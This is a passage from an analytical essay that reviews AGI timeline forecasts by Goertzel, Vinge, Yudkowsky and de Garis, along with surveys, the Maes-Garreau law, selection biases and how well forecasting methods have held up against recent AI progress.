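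In *Webmind* (Goertzel, 2001), an article from the same month, Goertzel promised less for the first version. He estimated that with new funding the team could finish it in "9-24 months", between January 2002 and April 2003. It would converse in simple English and learn from experience, but it would be "significantly stupider than humans overall". A version that could compete with humans might follow within a couple of years, and a dramatically smarter one a few years after that. On this timetable, human-level AI would have arrived around 2004 or 2005 and superhuman AI before 2010.

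The company missed its date. Goertzel's own estimate, strictly speaking, was never tested, because he didn't get the funding. He blamed the collapse partly on bad luck, since a foreign media company had pulled out of a multimillion-dollar investment after eight months of negotiations. He wished he had raised five years of funding at the start. He also thought the team could build the machine again "pretty bloody fast" with everything it had learned.

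More money might not have been enough. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, a program that is 300 times too slow has to wait about twelve years for the hardware to catch up:

1.5 years × log₂(300) ≈ 12 years

Goertzel hoped to avoid the wait with more efficient code, and one engineer had already rewritten the most critical parts in about 5,000 lines. But a faster program would only have let the team begin teaching it. They expected it to understand human life by analogy with its own experience, for example by relating "moving to a new house" to moving files between directories. They hadn't got this to work yet, so nobody knew how much the program could learn that way.

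### Counting down to 2016

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", a forecast he qualified with "if we really, really try". A year later he gave an updated version with nine years in the title, as Wood (2008) notes in *Anticipating the singularity*. At the 2009 Singularity Summit he told the audience that seven years were left, according to The New Atlantis (2009). He returned to ten years in an essay he wrote in 2010 and published in a 2014 book.

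| Year | Years left | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Ten | 2016 |
| 2007 | Nine | 2016 |
| 2009 | Seven | 2016 |
| 2010, when he wrote the essay | Ten | 2020 |
| 2014, when he published it | Ten | 2024 |

Until 2009, Goertzel lowered the number of years in his forecast as time passed, so the deadline stayed at 2016 instead of moving later with each forecast. He then went back to ten years, which moved the deadline to 2020, or to 2024 for anyone who counted from the book's publication.

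Oddly, the return to ten years fits his condition better than the countdown does. If AGI takes ten years of serious effort, the clock can't start before the effort does:

date of AGI = year the effort starts + 10

In 2009, Goertzel shortened his forecast from ten years to seven, which implied that people had been trying hard since 2006. But he ended his talk that year by asking for money and C++ programmers. If the serious effort had not yet begun, AGI was still ten years away by his forecast, and the ten years would start only when that effort did.

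Goertzel (2007) also gave dates for two ways to reach AGI, in a talk published in Terasem Movement's *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*. He thought that copying how the brain works would take until around 2040, because neuroscientists didn't understand higher-level thought at all. He proposed 2020 for designing a mind with the methods of computer science, if funders made a concerted effort. He had no time to explain why he chose that date, and joked that "twenty, twenty" had a nice ring to it. He said his own project, Novamente, could reach AGI in five years if it had enough funding and everything went right.

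In 2007 Goertzel was therefore offering 2012, 2016 and 2020. These dates don't contradict one another, because each is about what could happen in favourable conditions. But for the same reason, we learn little from them about what he expected.

### The comparison with the Manhattan Project

Goertzel's main argument was that the date of AGI depends on how hard people try to build it. He compared AGI to the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built an atomic bomb within a few years once the government decided to pay for one. Someone extrapolating from the peacetime pace of nuclear research would have expected the bomb much later.

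He also believed that hardly anyone was trying to build AGI. In 2001 he had passed on an estimate by the AI theorist Peter Voss. Voss thought that 80 percent of AI researchers didn't believe in general intelligence, and that 80 percent of the others considered it impossible or very distant. Of those left, 80 percent worked on narrow projects because these brought quicker results, and 80 percent of the remainder had the wrong ideas. This leaves:

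0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16 percent

That is about one AI researcher in 600, and Voss added that nearly all of this small group lacked the resources to carry out their ideas. If he was roughly right, a modest programme could have multiplied the effort many times.

However, the Manhattan Project started from well-tested physics. By 1942 physicists knew that a splitting uranium nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, and they had estimated how much uranium a bomb would need. AGI researchers had nothing comparable, as Goertzel conceded in his 2007 talk, calling the computer-science approach riskier than copying the brain: "Maybe we're not smart enough, maybe the designs we think of will fail."

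His forecast therefore also depends on the design being right. Suppose the design has a 30 percent chance of being workable, and a well-funded team with a workable design has a 50 percent chance of finishing within ten years. Then the chance of AGI in ten years is only 15 percent, even with all the effort Goertzel wanted.

### Novamente and OpenCog

Goertzel thought he already had the right design. He started Novamente in 2001, after Webmind closed, and worked on it with several Brazilian colleagues. The name can mean "new mind" and is also Portuguese for "again".

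For years Novamente was a spare-time project. In early 2007 Goertzel estimated that it was about 40 percent complete, and three people were working on it full time. At the average pace up to then, the team would have finished in about 2016, the year his countdown ended. But the earlier Webmind program was still far from intelligent when nearly all its code had been written.

The team sold parts of Novamente to customers such as the US National Institutes of Health and army intelligence, who used them to find patterns in data or analyse language. None of these customers wanted to pay for a system that could understand itself. Goertzel concluded that the main lesson of such work was how different it was from AGI.

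Goertzel planned to raise Novamente like a child in a simulated world built on a video game engine. The program controlled one humanoid figure and a human teacher controlled another. In early 2007 the two figures were playing fetch, and the teacher would hide an object to test whether the program would still treat the object as existing. He chose a simulation over a robot because it was cheaper and easier for a scattered team to share.

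In 2008 he and his colleagues released part of the Novamente code as an open-source project called OpenCog. It is built around a single network of knowledge, in which nodes stand for things and ideas and links stand for the relations between them. Each node or link has numbers for how likely it is to be true and how much attention it deserves.

Goertzel distinguished several kinds of memory, including those for facts, skills and past events, and gave each its own methods. Probabilistic logic handles facts, and a program that imitates evolution learns skills. Another component shifts attention towards whatever has recently been useful. All of them read from the same network and write their results back to it.

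If a virtual dog has to fetch a ball that has rolled behind a wall, the logic component infers that the ball still exists and is probably behind the wall. The evolutionary component tries variations on small programs for getting there. The attention component keeps the system focused on the ball and the wall, not the colour of the sky. Goertzel called this kind of cooperation "cognitive synergy", and much of his confidence rested on it.

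The idea is attractive because each method is too slow on its own. A plan with ten steps and ten options at each step has 10¹⁰ (ten billion) versions. If the other components can rule out all but three options at each step, only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions are left. But if one component wrongly rules out the only option that works, the search fails however fast it runs. Webmind's hundreds of interacting settings were an early sign that getting the methods to work together would be hard.

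In his 2009 talk, Goertzel showed a simulation in the virtual world Second Life to illustrate the ambiguity of language. A reporter for The New Atlantis called ambiguity a "weirdly low-level problem" for a talk with such a grand title, because AI researchers had been working on it since the field began. Goertzel also described AI programs that had made useful discoveries in scientific data, but these were specialised tools.

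By 2016 the best-known machine connected with Goertzel's work was Sophia, a humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics. He led the team that wrote its software, according to TWIML AI's biography *Ben Goertzel*. Sophia could hold a conversation on stage but relied heavily on prepared answers. Nothing Novamente or OpenCog had produced by the end of 2016 was close to AGI.

### What other AGI researchers expected in 2009

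Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel also surveyed 21 people who attended an AGI conference in Washington in March 2009, asking when they expected AGI. According to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), eleven were academics, including six PhD students; six led research at independent AI organisations or information technology organisations; two were researchers at large corporations; one was an administrator at a non-profit; and one was a patent attorney. All but four were actively doing AI research.

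The survey covered four milestones: passing the Turing test by being mistaken for a human in conversation, solving problems as well as a third grader, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and reaching superhuman intelligence. For the Turing test, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance by 2020, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

The dates varied widely. A blog post that borrowed the article's title, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), reports, from one of its charts, that 42 percent expected a machine to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years and 38 percent expected one to match the third-grader in that time. In *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, the Slashdot user destinyland counted seven of the 21 who expected Nobel-quality work within twenty years and five who expected superhuman intelligence as well.

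The respondents also disagreed about the order of the milestones. Some thought a machine would do Nobel-quality science before passing the Turing test, because to pass as human it would have to hide its strengths and fake human quirks. They agreed only that superhuman intelligence would not come before the others.

AI Impacts points out that people who go to a conference on AGI are probably more optimistic about it than other AI researchers. Goertzel and colleagues mention a 2006 poll that asked academics, most of whom did not work on AGI, when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In that poll, 41 percent answered "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent "never". In the journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel concluded only that people should take the possibility of near-term human-level AI seriously.

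Even this optimistic group gave little support to Goertzel's forecast. The median respondent saw only a 10 percent chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2020, four years after Goertzel's date for the singularity.

Most respondents did not think money was the obstacle. When asked to imagine $100 billion a year for AGI research, they changed their dates by only a few years, though a typing error led some of them to read the figure as $1 billion. Several thought so much money would slow the field down by turning scholars into fundraisers and administrators. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Several advised against a "Manhattan Project" devoted to one approach and preferred modest grants to many groups.

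Goertzel and colleagues observed that these researchers had the most to gain from new funding, so their doubts were probably sincere. Their answers count against Goertzel's argument that effort determines the date. The researchers could have been wrong about this, though, and later events suggest that many were.

### Whether anyone really tried

Goertzel never got the large, sustained programme he wanted for his own design. If "we" meant his team and its backers, the condition was not met by 2016, so the ten-year forecast is untested.

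Webmind's AI project had fifty scientists and engineers at its peak, which was a serious effort at the time. While the money lasted, Goertzel twice believed the team had almost finished, and he was wrong both times. He tended to underestimate how long the work would take even when he could pay for it, so an estimate of ten years with full funding was probably too short as well.

If Goertzel's "we" meant people in general, others have now made the effort. Google DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build AGI, and investors are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. Progress has been much faster than most academics expected in 2006, so Goertzel was right that money and talent could change the date.

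But anyone grading the forecast would have to choose when the effort began. Ten years from DeepMind's founding in 2010 is 2020, in which case the forecast was wrong. Ten years from OpenAI's founding in December 2015 is the end of 2025, which was also too early unless one accepts a generous definition of AGI. Ten years from the investment boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is 2032, in which case the forecast is still open.

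The effort also might not have worked in 2006. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020 would have cost 2⁷ = 128 times as much in 2006. Goertzel could answer that his design needed less computing power, but nobody has shown that the design would have worked.

A conditional forecast of this kind can be proved wrong only if the forecaster says beforehand who has to make the effort, how much they have to spend and on what design. Goertzel told his audience in 2007 that Novamente could succeed in five years if it had "enough funding" and everything went right. He could therefore explain any delay by saying that the funding had not been enough or that something had gone wrong.

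### Forecasts since the late 2010s

In the late 2010s Goertzel was still saying that AGI was about ten years away. Since then he has shortened his estimates and attached weaker conditions to them, or none.

| When he said it | What he said | Implied date | What has to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2010s | About ten years | Late 2020s | Human-level AGI |
| 2023–24, before a summit in Panama | Three to eight years | About 2027 to 2032 | AI that matches and then surpasses human capability |
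| March 2024, at the summit | Most likely 2029 or 2030, possibly 2027 | 2027 to 2030 | Human-level or superhuman AI |
| Early 2026 | "Possible, not probable" in 2026 | 2027 or 2028 as his best guess | A machine that matches human-level thinking |
| February 2026 | Humans keep an edge for "a couple more years" | About 2028 | AI that can make imaginative leaps as well as people |
| By May 2026 | A window of twelve to eighteen months | 2027 | The first human-level AGI |
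| 2026, in a debate | 2029 | 2029 | Human-level AGI, then superintelligence within months |

The estimate of three to eight years comes from Koetsier's interview *AGI in 3 to 8 years*. Goertzel repeated the range in his closing remarks at the Beneficial AGI Summit, according to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* (2024). That headline and the title of Al-Sibai's report, *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*, both use his earliest date. Al-Sibai reports that Goertzel thought 2029 or 2030 more likely, so it would be unfair to call his forecast wrong if AGI does not arrive in 2027.

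Goertzel gave his best guess of 2027 or 2028 in his own article in Electronic Specifier, *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*. His remark about imaginative leaps, which Cryptonewz (2026) reports from a conference in Hong Kong, is too vague to grade strictly. The window of twelve to eighteen months comes from his recruiting appeal, *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, and refers to the time available to prepare for the first human-level AGI. He had an obvious reason to make that sound urgent. In his debate with Shapira, he put AGI at 2029.

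Two other statements are undated, so they are hard to place in time. In TechRadar's *Well, the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad*, Goertzel expected human-level AGI in "three to five years". He added that this was about the same as Ray Kurzweil's forecast of 2029, which gives a grader an approximate year to check. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made that forecast in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The episode notes for a podcast by Wilser list Goertzel's timeline as "1–3 years? 2029?".

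The same notes mention a "PhD test" for human-level AGI. This sounds much stricter than his definition of intelligence at Webmind, which was "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment". By that standard, he was ready to call Webmind's first version intelligent, though he expected it to be stupider than people overall and admitted that the decision was subjective. Today's AI systems easily surpass the abilities he planned for that version, such as conversing in simple English and learning what a user likes, but he doesn't count them as AGI.

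Goertzel's dates have become steadier. Between 2006 and 2014, the year implied by his ten-year forecast moved from 2016 to 2024, so it remained ten years away. Since the late 2010s, his central estimates have stayed between about 2027 and 2030, and the time remaining has shrunk from ten years to between one and three.

### Why language models shortened his estimates

Goertzel doubts that larger language models will become AGI on their own. In his article for 2026, he wrote that continued scaling of current models "likely won't deliver this breakthrough". He complained that AI assistants forget their users, that the models produce confident-sounding falsehoods, and that much AI art remixes existing styles.

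But language models can learn language from text, which Goertzel's earlier systems could not do well. Language was the biggest problem at Webmind in 1999. The team tried to have the program learn it by finding patterns in texts, and when this worked badly, they fell back on rules linguists had written by hand. Language models also learn from patterns in text, but with vastly more text and computing power. Someone who wants to combine several methods in one mind can now use a language model as one of them.

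Goertzel is trying to build AGI with Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning. If neural networks can supply the language and general knowledge, his team has less to invent. He can therefore expect AGI sooner than before and still believe that the language model is only a component.

He also argues from hardware. He told Shapira that researchers keep finding new kinds of software as the available computing power approaches that of the brain, roughly as Kurzweil had expected. This is the old method of estimating a date from the brain's computing power, and it doesn't depend on any one AI design. But Goertzel added that nobody had foreseen the order in which AI would acquire its abilities.

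Goertzel expected that in 2026 AI would contribute to mathematical problems that had been open for decades, possibly including the Millennium Prize problems. AI systems have since solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November, as Williams recounts. The results are a little awkward for his other views, because they came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop large language models, and not from a design like Hyperon. He can fairly reply that these companies did more than enlarge their language models, and that a machine can excel at mathematics without being an AGI.

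### What he has said about the dates that passed

Apart from his guess of around 2040 for copying the brain, every date Goertzel gave before the late 2010s has passed. Webmind did not finish its program in 2002, Novamente did not produce AGI by 2012, and there was no singularity in 2016 or AGI in 2020. The ten years counted from his 2014 book ended in 2024. All his later dates have not yet passed, although AGI would now have to arrive within weeks to come in 2026.

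In 2001 Goertzel admitted that creating real machine intelligence was "taking longer than I'd initially projected". He explained that his earlier work had been mostly theoretical and that he had no experience of engineering large software systems. In 2007 he proposed 2020 as a date, though he said it was much easier to predict what will happen than when, and observed that even Microsoft couldn't tell how long its next version of Windows would take.

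Goertzel later gave a more favorable account of his record. He told Shapira that he had agreed with Kurzweil about 2029 when *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, and disagreed only about what would follow. Kurzweil put the singularity in 2045, but Goertzel expected a human-level AGI to improve itself much faster than that.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2007 talk, in which he said he would take a "potshot" at Kurzweil's predictions about AI and offered much earlier dates. The two accounts are consistent if 2029 was his forecast for the normal pace of research, and 2016 and 2020 were dates he thought a determined effort could meet. In that case, the date of his real forecast has not yet arrived, and the forecast looks respectable. But the evidence for this reading is his own recollection some twenty years later, and at the time he put the more exciting number in the titles of his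 talks.

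## What the forecasts have in common and where they differ

These are the main dates the four men and their organisations gave, with the results up to December 2026.

| Forecaster | Year made | Date or range | Type of forecast | Basis | Result | Later stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence, 2005–2030 | Range | Hardware trend, four possible routes | Open | Kept until his death in 2024 |
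| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity, about 2025 | Point date | Hardware trend | Wrong, perhaps by only a few years | Moved to 2008, later disowned |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | Seed AI by 2010 | Target date | Race against nanotechnology | Missed | Disowned |
| Singularity Institute | 2001 | Superhuman AI, 2005–2020 | Range | Its own design | Wrong | Disowned by Yudkowsky |
| De Garis | 1989 | Artilects, 2009–2039 | Relative date | Brain-like computers and neuroscience | Open | Moved to late in the century |
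| De Garis | 1993 | Billion-neuron brain by 2001 | Target date and prediction | His own project | Missed | Moved to about 2005 |
| De Garis | 1996 | Artilects, late 21st century | Rough period | A guess about neuroscience | Open, but looks too late | Kept |
| Webmind Inc. | 2001 | Human-level AI, mid-2002 | Target date | Its own design | Missed | Goertzel admitted the work was taking longer |
| Goertzel | 2006 | Singularity, 2016 | Conditional on effort | His own design, Manhattan Project comparison | Untested for his own team | Moved to 2020, then 2024 |
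| Goertzel | 2007 | AGI from Novamente, 2012 | Conditional on funding | His own design | Untested | Gave later dates |
| Goertzel | 2024 | AGI, most likely 2029 or 2030 | Point dates | Language models, hardware trend | Open | Roughly kept |

People who distrust such dates tend to suspect that the forecaster wants to live to see the singularity, picks a date about twenty years away out of habit, or is too optimistic about his own project.

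### Dates within the forecaster's lifetime

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to become immortal by copying their minds into computers, and that they seemed to expect the technology shortly before they were due to die. In 1993 she gave a talk about this in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she looked at everyone she could find who had publicly predicted such copying, and each person's predicted date matched the year they would turn seventy.

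Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, reports in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point* that Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data. Nobody can now check how many people she included or how close the match was. In 2007 Kelly tried something similar for the singularity. He and a researcher charted all the predictions they could find against the forecasters' birth dates. Half of the predictions put the singularity within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming a lifespan of 100 years.

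Kelly used this to propose the "Maes-Garreau law", named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, which holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them. Only half of the cases fit the law, which is weak support, especially since the assumed lifespan was generous. The law is also much weaker than Maes's finding that the dates fall close to the end of the predictor's life, because a thirty-year-old who expects to live to eighty satisfies it with any date in the next fifty years.

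Critics complained that the chart turned ranges into points. Kelly listed Yudkowsky under 2005, the earliest year of a range that ran to 2020, and Bostrom under 2004, although Bostrom had spread his estimate over the whole century. Kelly put the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky at 2070, but Minsky had also given "5 to 500" years. The chart left out well-known scientists who expected superintelligent AI long after their own deaths, which made the law look better supported than it was. Reducing Yudkowsky's range to 2005 doesn't affect the law, because he was still young in both 2005 and 2020.

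Of the four men, only Vinge fits the pattern Maes described. He turned seventy in 2014, three years before the middle of his forecast range. Yudkowsky won't turn seventy until 2049, and all his dates fell before he was fifty. Goertzel will turn seventy in 2036, twenty years after the end of his first countdown.

De Garis is a counterexample even to Kelly's weaker law. His first forecast, of 2009 to 2039, gave him a fair chance of seeing a true artilect, but he later moved the date out of his own lifetime. He was born in 1947, so he would be well over a hundred by the time of his artilect war, and he expected to die in the 2030s without seeing a true artilect. He was a Cosmist at heart and had reason to hope that artilects would come sooner, which counts against the objection that Kelly's law covers only favourable predictions and a war with billions of deaths isn't favourable.

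Larger samples don't support the lifetime explanation either. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 (22 percent) put AI within five years of that date. If the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, about 17 percent would have fallen in that window.

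AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* applies another test to a cleaned version of the same data. It found almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and the number of years they predicted until AI. If people placed AI near the end of their lives, the correlation would be strongly negative, because older forecasters would expect AI sooner.

This evidence is about human-level AI, which wouldn't by itself save anyone from death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that the law might still hold for mind copying or the singularity, which could save people. Vinge's forecast fits the law, but this is weak support for that possibility, because he didn't present the singularity as a rescue and expected the human era to end shortly afterwards.

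### Dates 15 to 25 years away

Armstrong and Sotala found better evidence for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. They used 257 predictions about AI since 1950, gathered by researchers for the Singularity Institute, of which 95 gave dates for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or, if the forecaster gave probabilities, the year with even odds. This loses information, as Kelly's chart did, but a midpoint represents a range more fairly than its earliest year.

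Of the 95 predictions Armstrong and Sotala examined, 34 (36 percent) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. A forecaster has an incentive to choose such a date because it is near enough to make his work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove him wrong during his current career. The share was similar for experts (21 of 62) and non-experts (13 of 33), and 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern, so Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing.

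The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person arrived at a prediction, whose possible entries included "expert authority". Moravec and Good therefore appeared in both groups, and Goertzel counted as a non-expert. Sotala (2016), in a reply with the same title, accepted the correction and explained that he and Armstrong had misunderstood each other about what the data meant. By then Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the false result in their 2014 paper.

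After the correction, Armstrong counted again with the forecasters sorted by occupation. This time he looked at dates 10 to 25 years ahead:

| Group | Share of dates 10 to 25 years ahead |
|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% |
| Futurists | 47% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% |
| Everyone else | 13% |
| All groups together | 36% |

Armstrong thought that every group except "everyone else" still preferred this period. But the window is now fifteen years instead of ten, and it contains the same 36 percent of predictions overall, so the dates seem less tightly clustered than in the original study. The groups are also small. AI Impacts had cut the collection to 65 predictions by removing duplicates and other unsuitable entries, and only 13 of them came from AGI researchers.

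If forecasters choose how many years ahead to set their dates out of habit, that number shouldn't shrink over time. It hardly did in the cleaned data, where forecasters before and after 2000 gave similar numbers. But most of them wrote within twenty years of one another, so there was little time for a difference to appear.

A distance that never shrinks isn't necessarily a sign of bias. If an event has the same chance *p* of happening every year, like the decay of a radioactive atom, the average wait from any moment is:

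average wait = 1 ÷ *p*

If an event has a constant 5 percent chance of happening each year, the average wait is always twenty years, however long people have waited. Someone who thinks AI depends on an unpredictable breakthrough could use this to defend a forecast that stays twenty years away, but it doesn't work for forecasts based on hardware, because the gap between computers and the brain narrows every year.

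Vinge's 1993 forecast fits the pattern, since Armstrong's method puts it 24 years ahead. The other men's forecasts don't fit. Yudkowsky's were 29 years ahead in 1996 and 11 in 1997, Goertzel's was ten years ahead in 2006, and de Garis's went from about 35 years ahead to most of a century. Vinge also kept the same deadline, which was only 12 years away when he last repeated it. Goertzel's forecast was more like the joke, since he returned to ten years after counting down to seven.

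Recent surveys still give dates in this period. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 when machines would outperform people at every task. The researchers gave even odds of this happening by 2047, then 24 years away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050, again 24 years away. The two surveys used different definitions, so the three-year difference doesn't show that anyone's forecast moved later.

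Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that estimated dates have moved earlier over the past five years, whether they come from surveys, prediction markets or models of computing power. The date in the 2023 survey was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey one year before. A habit of predicting the same number of years ahead can't explain this trend, because it would move the dates one year later each year. Forecasters seem to be reacting to what AI can do, or at least to one another.

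### Builders and observers

Armstrong and Sotala note that project managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take, provided it isn't their own. These forecasts fit that observation well. De Garis gave himself eight years to build his artificial brain, Goertzel thought Novamente could reach AGI in five, and the Singularity Institute expected to finish in seven to nine. Vinge, who had no project of his own, put superhuman intelligence 12 to 37 years away.

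Some of the forecasters also gave earlier dates for their own work than for other people's. In 2007 Goertzel's date for his own project was eight years earlier than his date for a concerted effort in computer science. De Garis expected his artificial brain within a decade and artilects near the end of the century, though these were very different machines. In 1996 Yudkowsky put the singularity in 2025, based on hardware. Once he believed he knew how to build a seed AI, he thought 2025 was ridiculously late.

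Researchers in general show a similar difference. According to AI Impacts, among people who made public predictions from 2000 onwards, the median date was 2033 for those working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. Its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* finds that the most optimistic members of the two groups differed by about five years and the least optimistic by at least sixty.

AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* suggests several reasons. AGI researchers may be too optimistic about their own projects, or they may be close enough to the work to see something that others don't. Or they may have chosen the field because they already thought AGI was near. The futurists' forecasts in the collection support this last reason, since the futurists weren't building anything and their median date, 2030, was slightly earlier than the AGI researchers', though there were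 only six futurists.

In the 2020s, builders have been better guides than observers, despite their poor record up to 2012. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of results. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to eighteen. AI researchers, the general public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records on political questions, all underestimated progress. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher thought AI would solve a mathematical problem like the Millennium Problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

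An earlier tournament had a similar result. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast how well AI would do on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025, and it won one in July 2025.

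The company leaders probably did better than Goertzel and Yudkowsky because they had an easier task. They were forecasting only months ahead, about systems that already worked and that improved steadily with more computing power. In 2001 Goertzel and Yudkowsky were predicting when a program that had never worked would become a mind. Armstrong and Sotala call these two kinds of progress "grind", which people can schedule fairly well, and "insight", which they can't. They used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how hard it is to predict the date of an insight. An Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, decades before the median researcher in the 2024 survey expected AI to solve such a problem.

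The recent results also show that correcting for a bias found in old forecasts is risky. Someone who had concluded from Yudkowsky's and Goertzel's forecasts that AI always takes longer than enthusiasts expect, and so moved the 2022 estimates later, would have made them less accurate.

### How the methods fared

Confidence in one's own design has the worst record. De Garis's brain, Webmind, the Singularity Institute's seed AI and Novamente all missed their dates. If such projects normally met their deadlines half the time, and the four results were independent, the chance of four misses would be:

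0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

The results aren't quite independent, since Goertzel was behind both Webmind and Novamente. He could also blame the failures on a lack of money, but the designs led to no progress later either, when others had far more money.

Extrapolating hardware trends worked better and gave quite good predictions of the hardware itself. The two forecasts that relied on those trends most, Vinge's range and Yudkowsky's 1996 estimate of 2025, may turn out to be the best of the early ones. If superhuman intelligence arrived in 2030, Vinge's range would be right and Yudkowsky's 1996 estimate would be only five years too early. His revised date of 2008 would be 22 years too early, Goertzel's 2016 would be 14 years too early, and de Garis's forecast would be about 60 years too late.

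The 2022 tournament also gives some support to simple trend extrapolation. Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, couldn't beat a rule that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. The forecasts also covered only a few years, and the questions were mostly about measurable quantities. A trend in computing power gives a date for AI only if the forecaster assumes how much power a mind needs, and Yudkowsky later objected to the method for this reason. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters who argued from Moore's law to AI often didn't show that AI needs no new insights.

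Vinge's forecast benefited from a wide range, but the Singularity Institute's failed even though its range covered 16 years. Yudkowsky had only moved the ends of a much narrower guess outward by a few years, and adding five years to each side can't fix a range whose middle is wrong by decades. Vinge's range was wider, at 26 years. It also started later, twelve years after he wrote it, while the institute's started four years after publication.

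### A small and selected sample

These four men are famous partly because they gave bold dates. Someone who thought in 1993 that superhuman intelligence was two centuries away would have had little reason to write a paper about it, and few people would remember one. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates get more publicity, including that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't share. It puts the effect on median dates at less than a decade. For example, the AGI researchers in the 2009 survey gave a median date of 2040 for the Turing test, seven years later than the median in public statements by similar people.

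Career choice adds another bias. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI, especially AGI, so they may have been optimistic before they became experts. AGI researchers predict dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, and AI researchers predict dates several decades earlier than everyone else. AI Impacts treats these gaps as rough upper limits on the bias and concludes that published predictions are probably too early by decades, but can't rule out that AGI researchers know more. Yudkowsky, de Garis and Goertzel all decided to build thinking machines when most researchers considered the goal hopeless, so we should expect them to be more optimistic than almost anyone.

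These forecasts also weren't independent. Vinge and Yudkowsky both relied on estimates of the brain's computing power, de Garis and Goertzel worked together in Xiamen, and all four wrote for the same small community. Any agreement among their dates is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

When enough people name dates, some of them will be right by luck. Suppose 65 people, as many as in AI Impacts' cleaned collection, each pick a year at random from the same century. The chance that at least one of them is within two years of the true date, unless that date is near either end of the century, is:

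1 − 0.95⁶⁵ ≈ 96%

Picking out that person afterwards and praising his foresight would be a mistake, and the same caution applies to Vinge. If superhuman intelligence had arrived in 2009, people might now be praising Yudkowsky's forecast as wise and treating Vinge's range as a vague hedge.

A forecaster's reasons can be checked separately from his date. Vinge argued that better hardware would make several routes possible, and thought connecting people to computers was very likely easier than pure AI. If a company uses huge data centres to create a superhuman AI by 2030, he will be right about hardware and the date but apparently wrong about which route was easiest. If someone reaches AGI in 2029 just by making language models larger, Goertzel's date will be correct even though he said this method was unlikely to work.

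Results from short-term forecasts don't yet show whose reasoning is best. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who predicted benchmark scores and other results for 2025. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. That is possible because two people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about how much those scores matter. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate its methods against. The failed dates of the 1990s and 2000s show that some forecasts were too early, but nobody can measure by how much until AGI exists.
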